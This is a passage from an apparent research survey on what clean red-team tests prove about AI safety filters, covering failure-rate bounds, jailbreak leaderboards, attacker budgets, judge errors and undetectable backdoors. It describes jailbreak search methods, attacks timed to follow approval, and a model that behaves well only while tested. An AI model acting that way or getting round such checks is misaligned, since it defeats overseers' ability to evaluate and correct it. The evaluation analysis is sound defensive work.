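As r approaches 1, p_min grows without limit, because no test can separate two nearly equal rates. When r = 0, an acceptable system never fails, and Λ becomes (1 − p)^N. Setting Λ = 0.05 then gives the zero-failure bound again.

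To "certify" in this sense is to distinguish p from rp, and a test can fail to do that while showing that both are very low. For example, 100,000 clean independent trials can't distinguish a failure rate of ten in a million from one of five in a million, but they put an upper bound of 30 in a million on the rate. Kaur accepts that this bound is available whatever the size of the test. A developer who would accept any rate below 100 in a million therefore has enough evidence. Developers should base the acceptable rate on the harm each failure does and the number of attempts expected, and then derive r from that rate, because a conventional r of 0.5 can make an adequate test look hopeless.

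A stricter judge can also move a category of harm across the boundary by counting borderline answers as failures, which raises the failure rate, perhaps above p_min. But a clean result then concerns borderline answers, and developers need a further argument to connect those with the serious ones.

Showing that one version of a system fails less often than another takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of either. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Bounding a single version's failure rate at 1% takes 299 prompts, provided none of them produces a failure.

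### One failure against a clean sheet

Suppose one of the N trials had succeeded. That success is 1/r times as likely under the unacceptable rate, while the other N − 1 trials still favour the acceptable one:

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(N−1).

On a logarithmic scale, a clean sheet contributes about Np(1 − r) in favour of the acceptable rate, and a single failure contributes about ln(1/r) − Np(1 − r) against it. The two are equal at what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

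p× ≈ ln(1/r) / (2N(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, one failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence at p = 0.00133. At lower values of p, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and at p = 0.0001 it is about 26 times as strong.

Above the crossing rate, a clean sheet carries more evidence than a single failure. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks, noting that at p = 1% it carries 1.4 times as much. This helps benchmarks less than it seems to, because at that value of p both results favour the lower failure rate. A failure rate of 1% would produce an average of 5.2 failures in 520 prompts, and a rate of 0.5% would produce 2.6. One failure is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate. The preprint notes that the direction changes at twice the crossing rate. A clean sheet therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when p is between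 1.33 and about 2.67 in 1,000.

The crossing rate is less sensitive to r than p_min is, at least for middling values of r. It falls from 2.5 in 1,000 at r = 0.1 to 1.0 in 1,000 at r = 0.9. As r approaches 0, it grows without limit, because a single failure rules out the hypothesis that failures never happen.

These calculations concern how often the system fails. Developers often want to know whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all, and a single reproduced failure nearly settles that. Kaur gives such a failure a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure that isn't real. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100. A clean result for a rare harm hardly changes the odds that the system can produce it. For a frozen filter, whether a failure is possible may well matter more than how often it occurs, because anyone can copy a prompt that has worked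 once.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The bound for 3,000 trials assumes that the trials are independent. But benchmark writers often produce prompts by filling in templates or paraphrasing. A filter that blocks one version of a request will probably block the next, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, a formula from survey sampling:

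design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of prompts per family, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose the red team had written 120 templates and made 25 variants of each, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 882 independent ones. The zero-failure bound rises from 0.10% to 0.34%, which allows about 34,000 failures in ten million attempts instead of 10,000. If ρ were 1, the 3,000 prompts would count as only 120 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 2.5%.

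The design effect corrects variances, so using it in a zero-failure bound is only a first approximation. Where clustering matters, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the same figures, this model gives a bound of about 0.20%. Both methods need a value for ρ, which a clean test can't provide because all its results are the same. Evaluators would have to estimate ρ elsewhere, for instance by running the prompts against a weaker filter that some of them defeat, and then assume that the same value applies to the safety measure being tested.

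The count is even smaller with human attackers. If all 183 participants in Anthropic's exercise ran separate campaigns and none succeeded, the bound would be 1.6% per campaign, regardless of how many thousands of hours they spent. The strength of the evidence from each campaign depends on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, and Kaur has a separate measure for this.

### From test prompts to real use

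A bound of 0.1% applies only to attempts that come from the same source as the red team's. Suppose the filter blocks every harmful request in English and none in Welsh, and that one test prompt in 100,000 is in Welsh. A set of 3,000 test prompts has a 97% chance of including no Welsh, in which case the test is clean. If half the harmful requests in real use are in Welsh, the filter fails on half of all harmful requests.

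Kaur makes the general point that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless we assume some link between the distribution of test inputs and the distribution of inputs in use. Without that assumption, all the failures may lie in a region that the test almost never samples and that users visit nearly all the time.

One could assume that no kind of request is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 10, the bound in the running example rises from 0.1% to 1%. With c = 1,000 it reaches 100%, which rules nothing out, and in the Welsh example c is 50,000. Any particular c is hard to justify when there are attackers, because they look for whatever the testers missed.

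To see how far benchmarks differ from real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, one based on word frequencies and one on a neural network. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so neither is evidence that the other resembles real use.

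That result matters less than it may seem because most people in the collection were asking ordinary questions, and a list of harmful requests ought to look different from those. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. The preprint states that its measurement does not show how far benchmarks are from real attack traffic.

Even a test whose prompts match real use can miss a weakness in one category of harm. If the 3,000 attempts cover ten categories equally, each category has only 300 trials and the bound for each is about 1%. The overall bound of 0.1% doesn't apply to, say, the biological weapons category. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches the related conclusion, in a formal model, that when the space of tasks is large, finite samples systematically include too few of the rare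 situations where losses are high, so oversight should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of that space instead of spreading evenly.

Averaging the ten category bounds causes the opposite error, giving an overall figure of 1%, ten times higher than the pooled trials justify. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5% level when people combine probabilities.

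### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers encountered these limits decades ago with aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

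If an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate sees it run for t₀ hours of testing without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant rate. The odds are therefore even that the program will last another t₀ hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing one. By the same formula, 3,000 clean attempts against a filter give even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and a chance of about three in 10,000 that the next ten million will all be clean.

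In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years with a single copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

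Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly, though they set it aside because such systems are not real-time systems. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at ten inputs a second saves no time. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at that speed.

A filter on a language model looks more like the exception, because a program can send it prompts in parallel. A bound of one in a million requires three million prompts, which 100 machines can send in a little over eight hours if each prompt takes a second. It is harder to get three million independent prompts that resemble real attacks, and then to judge the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have about 3,000 false alarms to check. The older conclusion still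 applies almost fully to expert attackers, whose campaigns take hours or days.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

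A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. The same is true of a filter that the developer patches after a successful attack.

Engineers have also tried to build very reliable systems from several less reliable parts. As with filters run in a row, this works only if the parts fail independently, and clean trials of each part on its own don't establish that. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

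Experimental evidence counts against assuming that failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Many more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers share nothing, because an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for another.

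### Prior evidence

The numbers so far have come from the test alone. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, think people should also use what they already know. A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution that expresses someone's beliefs about the failure rate before seeing the data. The data then update it.

Winkler and colleagues take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But a doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, should put the 95% bound at 0.11%. When Winkler and colleagues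 kept the expected risk at 0.15% and varied how firmly the doctor held that belief, the bound never went above 0.4%.

Using a "noninformative" prior, meant to assume no prior knowledge, doesn't give an objective answer either, because there are several to choose from. The choice often makes little difference, but it matters when there are no failures. For 3,000 clean attempts, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 0.10%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.064%. Other priors in the same family give bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

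Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound isn't always the cautious figure to use. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. Using their own estimate of the rate, which drew on medical knowledge of the test, it was about 5%. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that raised no false alarms in testing, because assuming the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the test makes the first real alarm easier to dismiss.

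The contrast agent works well as an example because the old agent had a long record in similar patients. A new filter may have no such record, and if a prior is strong enough to support a very low rate, the test adds little evidence. In the simplest case, a prior is equivalent to b clean attempts made in advance, and the bound becomes about 3/(N + b). To bring the bound down to one in a million with 3,000 real attempts, b has to be nearly three million, so the red team would supply a thousandth of the evidence.

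Littlewood and Strigini favour Bayesian methods, but they still conclude that a short test cannot justify much confidence in a long failure-free run. If engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, and can test it for only 1,000 hours, they must essentially believe it will run that long before they start testing. A good record with earlier products provides limited further assurance. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in 12. The formula also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either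 does alone, but in their judgement not dramatically more.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

One option Littlewood and Strigini suggest is to design the larger system so that nobody has to rely on software this heavily. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which safety-critical software could never be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting even that figure for a filter by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent attempts, representative of its real use, with no failures. Any further reduction in risk would have to come from separate safeguards.

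## What does a failed attack show about attackers who were not in the test?

The 3,000 failed attempts in the running example are evidence about the red team that made them. After release, the filter will face people whom the developer didn't choose, and some may have more skill or time than the red team.

### Average success and best success

Suppose every attacker has the same budget, say 100 hours and 10,000 prompts, which must cover the search for a working prompt. The average success is the probability that a random attacker, drawn from those who will attack the filter, gets through. The best success is the highest probability that any attacker could reach with that budget, which is what advantage functions measure in cryptography. If 999 attackers in 1,000 have no chance and the remaining one always gets through, the average success is 0.1% and the best success is 100%. The best success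 usually matters more for a filter, because whoever gets through can publish the prompt.

A successful attack puts a lower bound on the best success rate an attacker can achieve. If one red-teamer gets through in half of her campaigns, the best rate is at least about 50%. A failed attack gives no upper bound on its own, because somebody outside the test may do better. To get an upper bound, the developer has to assume that the tested attackers are at least as good as later ones. That is plausible if the testers are specialists and the later attackers are amateurs with little time. It is less plausible if the later attackers include everyone who will attack the system over several years, with newer tools and techniques that nobody had published at the time of the test.

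In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Those figures may well have been accurate for the attackers in the original tests, but they were very poor estimates of the highest success rate an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from their result what share of commercial systems would fall. Some developers now test against attackers who adapt. A system card Anthropic published in June 2026 has a section on such attackers, which includes a live bug bounty.

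### Random and expert attackers on the same models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attacker matters when the target stays the same. Their organisation, FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500 from the same blocks. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

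| Model (July 2026) | Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | Universal, of 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 per field, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 per field, if one exists |

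The expert's candidates worked about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 (77% compared with 6.3%) and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who tried only ten random candidates on Grok 4.5 would have had about an even chance of finding none that worked.

Even random search showed fairly well where a better attacker would do best. Across the ten combinations of field and model for Grok and Gemini, the random candidates' success rates ranked almost exactly as the expert's did (a rank correlation of 0.93). But both kinds of attacker worked from the same 67 blocks, so the correlation is no evidence about an attacker with different ones. FAR.AI also left out every attack that adjusts itself to the target's responses, including an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 as effective against the best-defended systems.

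The $58 in the table is an upper limit on what a break should cost, on average, for anyone who has FAR.AI's tools, since a cleverer attacker would pay less. It excludes the cost of building the tools. The $14,200 is meant as a lower limit. Timm and colleagues derive it from the rule of three, calculating the cost of the search as if about three candidates in the pool had worked when none did. They state with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This confidence applies only to attackers who draw candidates from a pool like theirs.

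Even with a fixed pool of candidates, the cost depends on how the attacker tests them. Finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs an estimated $581 if the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops those that fail on more than half. The estimate rises to about $6,200 if every candidate gets the full test.

Other attackers have succeeded where FAR.AI's candidates failed. None of the 1,500 was universal on OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5, either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Before releasing the model, OpenAI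 blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have faced a better-defended version. AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

### Budgets instead of polynomial time

A fixed filter has no growing n, so a polynomial-time limit on the attacker has no meaning. Its evaluators have to limit the attacker's queries, hours of expert work, computing power and access to the system's internals instead. The best success an attacker can achieve cannot fall when any of these limits is raised.

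Recent evaluations most often measure attack effort in expert hours. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. On one, an expert used an already public weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in ten minutes. The other required more than seven hours and a new technique. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In May 2026, its team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

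The time testers take to break a safeguard is an upper limit on the effort that the best attacker needs, since somebody else might be faster. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. The time also depends heavily on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer who quotes only the biological figure describes the best-defended part of the system. Hours are also hard to record. When Anthropic tested a later generation of its filters, described in January 2026, participants reported their own development time.

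Computing power is easier to count. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work. Boneh and Shoup's well-funded attacker, with 10,000 computers for ten years, has about 1,250 times as many hours if we count a GPU as one computer. These hours can't be converted into hours of expert work. AISI's experts needed only hours for some of their successful attacks on the same model, but we can't say what the automated search missed without knowing which search came first.

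Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attacks' computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because an attack would take more computation than current technology allows, but they would not call it secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. This distinction is sensible, although a defence that takes a day on a cluster to break may still stop most of the people who would try.

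Access to a model's internals can make an attacker's other resources almost irrelevant. Some attackers see only the model's text, others also see its numerical scores, and those who have its weights can inspect and change everything. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals and switch off separate filters with few resources. A test through a public website therefore gives no bound on what attackers who obtain the weights can do.

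If an attack budget is measured in money, it has to include the cost of failed attempts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) discusses a similar question about software bugs. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs in which its Mythos Preview model searched for flaws, and the run that found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the paper uses the cost of the whole campaign. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings. If that means 24 to 48, the average cost was at most about $420 to $830 each. By the same logic, if one red-teamer in 50 breaks a filter in six hours and the other 49 each fail after 100 hours, the break took about 4,900 hours of work.

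### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.1% and m = 1,000, this is 63%.

In the running example, the clean test left 0.1% as the upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt. The test therefore doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.1%, at which another attacker who makes 3,000 similar attempts, as many as the red team made, has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A fixed filter lacks the protection against repeated attempts that a negligible success probability provides, so its success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make.

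Developers can reduce the number of prompts an attacker can try by closing accounts. Suppose each prompt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter, and developers close an account after ten blocked prompts. Each account then gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success, and the attacker would need about 100 accounts to have a 63% chance. A test doesn't measure this protection if it lets red-teamers continue no matter how many of their prompts the filter blocks.

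The effect of repeating an attack depends on how success is spread across requests, as well as on the average success rate per attempt. Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average success rate of 1%. If each request works 1% of the time, an attacker who tries each one 392 times will get answers to about 98. If one request always works and the others never do, the same attacker will get only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They sent it 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings that control how it chooses words. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because more of the prompts had a small chance of working.

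### When two success rates can be compared

Repetition explains some misleading comparisons in the research literature. Chouldechova and colleagues require that the underlying probabilities be defined the same way, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its probability.

The main example of incoherence comes from a study of Llama 2 that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The experimenters tried the new attack by sampling eight answers to each request under each of 49 settings, then scored the most promising of the 392. They generated only one answer per request for the older attack. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give the older attack 392 attempts.

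Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack, repeating each one 50 times at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success may come from repeated attempts.

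A measurement can also be invalid because the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If a judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, a true success rate α shows up on average as

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose attacks on each of two systems have a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge labels about 80% of the answers from each system correctly. On the first system, the judge counts a share t = 0.9 of successful attacks and a share f = 0.3 of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 0.60. On the second, t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.46. The second system looks safer, although both are equally easy to attack.

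FAR.AI reported that human reviewers found its judge program had missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology and 5 of 44 in cyber. If the program missed a third of the successes for every biological jailbreak, one that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be quite that even, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks on an earlier Grok model. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber.

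Timm and colleagues' data don't fully support their claim that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models. The reviewers found no real successes among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody knows what share of successes the judge would miss on models from those two families. The difference between 385 universal jailbreaks and none is probably too large for judge errors to explain, but the counts of zero are less certain than they look.

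People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. After the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Some of these outputs might be successes if any answer to a forbidden question counts, but Anthropic would count none if an answer must give real help towards harm.

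### How much a failed campaign is worth

A high success rate against other systems doesn't by itself make a red team's failure informative. Kaur compares two probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that a campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and the other, q₀, is the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur expresses this as a number of bits, where each bit halves the odds:

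κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who started at even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. With a fixed list of prompts on which the model fails 0.1% of the time if it is unsafe and 0.05% if it is safe, it would take about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds by the same factor.

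With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns yield 2.92 bits of evidence. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failure provides no evidence. The preprint puts the difference between the two red teams at two orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a factor of about 5.4 per campaign. Kaur chose all of these values for illustration rather than measuring them.

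Attackers could succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model if, for example, the judge counts harmless answers as successes or the attack budget is too generous. Suppose a developer regards AISI's ten-minute model as unsafe and its seven-hour model as acceptable. A one-hour campaign would usually break only the ten-minute model, so its failure would be evidence that the model tested is acceptable. A 100-hour campaign would probably break both, so its success would not help to tell them apart, though it would be better for finding weaknesses to repair.

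To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a system they know is unsafe. If a red team fails to break the filter in the running example, the filter may be good or the team may be bad at attacking filters. The developer could build a second filter with a known weakness and have the team attack it too, without telling them which filter is which. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against these models.

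A few controls give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of ten campaigns break the weak filter, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 0.61. At that bound, with q₀ = 0.1, each failed campaign provides only about 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The planted weakness may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that behaves well only while under test would make the control misleading.

Anthropic's tests of its later filters include something close to a control. The company first had a model without safeguards answer the eight target requests, and it counted a jailbreak as successful if the answers it produced scored at least half as well as those. This confirms that the model can give harmful answers and that the judge can recognise them. It doesn't measure how often the same red-teamers would defeat a filter with a known weakness.

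Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur recommends using an upper bound to be cautious. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ known only to be below 0.5, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

A whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, so these values don't apply to its individual prompts. Counting 100 prompts as 100 trials worth 3.17 bits each would give 317 bits, enough to overcome any reasonable prior doubt, even though all the prompts may have relied on the same mistaken idea about how the filter works.

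Separate campaigns can share a mistaken idea too, if the red-teamers learned from the same sources. Suppose that 5% of unsafe filters have only weaknesses that none of the available testers know how to find, and that each campaign breaks the other 95% about 19 times in 20. Then q₁ is still 0.9, and one failed campaign still gives 3.17 bits of evidence. But an unsafe filter survives five campaigns about 5% of the time, and an acceptable one with q₀ = 0.1 survives them 59% of the time. The five failures together therefore give about 3.6 bits, which is little more than the first failure alone and far less than the 15.85 bits they would give if the campaigns were independent.

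## Are there failures that no test before deployment can find?

Some failures escape any red team that has to stop testing when the system is deployed. Theorists have proved this for adversaries that wait until testing is over, for hidden triggers planted during training, and for filters weaker than the model they guard. A red team can also miss a weakness because none of its members knows how to look for it, but a better team might find it.

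### Adversaries that wait for approval

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm an adversary can do by leaving a system alone until its evaluators approve it. The evaluators watch a series of trials, each of which either ends in a failure or doesn't. Approval is final, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The adversary can interfere with the system, can see when it has been approved, and keeps its access after that. The adversary could be an outsider who controls some of what the system reads, so the model itself need not be deceptive.

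Until approval, everything the evaluators see must have exactly the same probability distribution as it would with a clean system, one that no adversary touches. Matching the average failure rate isn't enough, because evaluators could notice differences in the order or clustering of failures. An adversary that does nothing until approval meets this condition.

The proof imagines putting a clean system and an attacked one through the same test, with the same chance events and the same random choices by the evaluators. The two runs are identical up to approval, so the evaluators approve both systems at the same moment or approve neither. After that, the adversary raises the failure rate from p_clean to v. Suppose the test approves clean systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and approval permits H uses without inspection. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

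H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ).

For example, suppose people will use a system 1,000 times. It fails 0.1% of the time when clean and 20% of the time under attack, and the test approves 95% of clean systems. A clean system would fail about once on average. The adversary causes at least 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.001) × 0.95, or about 189, extra failures on average.

A stricter test doesn't help, because the formula doesn't contain the number of trials or the confidence level. If the developer in the running example demanded three million clean attempts instead of 3,000, the adversary would only have to wait longer. The test affects the bound only through γ, so the evaluators can lower the bound only by rejecting clean systems. If they approved half of the clean systems, the bound would fall from 189 to about 100, and if they approved none, it would fall to zero.

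The upper confidence bound is still correct because it applies to the failure rate during the test, which was low. Singh compares the situation to defeat devices in cars, which kept emissions within the limits during official tests but not on the road.

The result comes from a single-author preprint, but the proof is a few lines long and easy to check. It assumes nothing about which problems are computationally hard, and it applies even to evaluators with unlimited computing power. The premises are more open to dispute, because the adversary has to exist, know when approval has happened and still have access afterwards. Someone who has privately found a prompt that gets past the filter meets all three conditions by keeping it secret until release.

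### Monitoring after approval

The bound assumes that nobody monitors the system once it is in use. Singh also analyses a monitor that counts failures and permanently shuts the system down if there are too many. The monitor starts from a reference rate, the highest failure rate expected of a clean system. For each of many higher rates, it calculates how many times more probable the record so far would be at that rate than at the reference rate. It averages these ratios and stops the system when the average reaches 1/α. The chance of stopping a clean system is at most α over the whole period.

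The averaging is needed because a monitor designed around one failure rate can miss an attacker who keeps to a lower one, and the number of failures above the reference rate then grows in proportion to H. With the averaged monitor, it grows only about as fast as the square root of H, even if the attacker can see the monitor's current value.

That general bound is useless for an example this small. With a reference rate of 0.1% and α = 5%, it permits about 361 failures above the reference rate in 1,000 uses, while an attacker facing no monitor would cause only about 200 failures in total. But the monitor performs much better than its bound. Calculating the average ratio directly for these figures shows that the monitor always triggers a shutdown by the eighth failure, however the attacker spaces them. If the attacker causes failures at the full 20% rate, the shutdown nearly always comes by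 the second failure.

The monitor still reacts only after a failure has happened, so it does little against harm that is irreversible the first time. It also requires a trustworthy record of failures. If the filter passes a harmful request and the user doesn't report it, the developer may never learn of the failure.

Singh found that interference timed to occur after approval caused many failures in simulated robot and banking tasks. Monitoring reduced these failures, partly by ending the tasks early.

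### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A supplier can also build a failure into a model before testing begins. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The model is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

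Such a backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage. The security parameter n stands for something like the amount of training data or the dimension of the problem. The paper has separate results for black-box testers, who can only submit inputs and read outputs, and white-box testers, who can also inspect the whole model.

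The black-box result covers every training method and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found even one input on which the altered and original models disagree would have forged a signature. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help a tester produce new ones.

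The white-box result holds even if the tester has all the model's weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The company runs the prescribed training method on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient program can tell the tampered numbers from truly random ones, so none can tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

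Goldwasser and colleagues point out an obstacle to certifying robustness. Even if a training method always produced models that small changes to the input couldn't fool, someone could produce a model that no efficient program could distinguish from those models, even though a small change to any input would fool it.

Suppose the developer in the running example bought the filter from an outside company. The black-box result is asymptotic, but it is easy to quantify because anyone who finds a trigger has directly forged a signature. If a guessed signature is valid with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance that any of the red team's 3,000 attempts sets off the backdoor is about 10⁻³⁵. The company can set it off every time, so the 0.1% upper confidence bound does not apply to the company's attacks.

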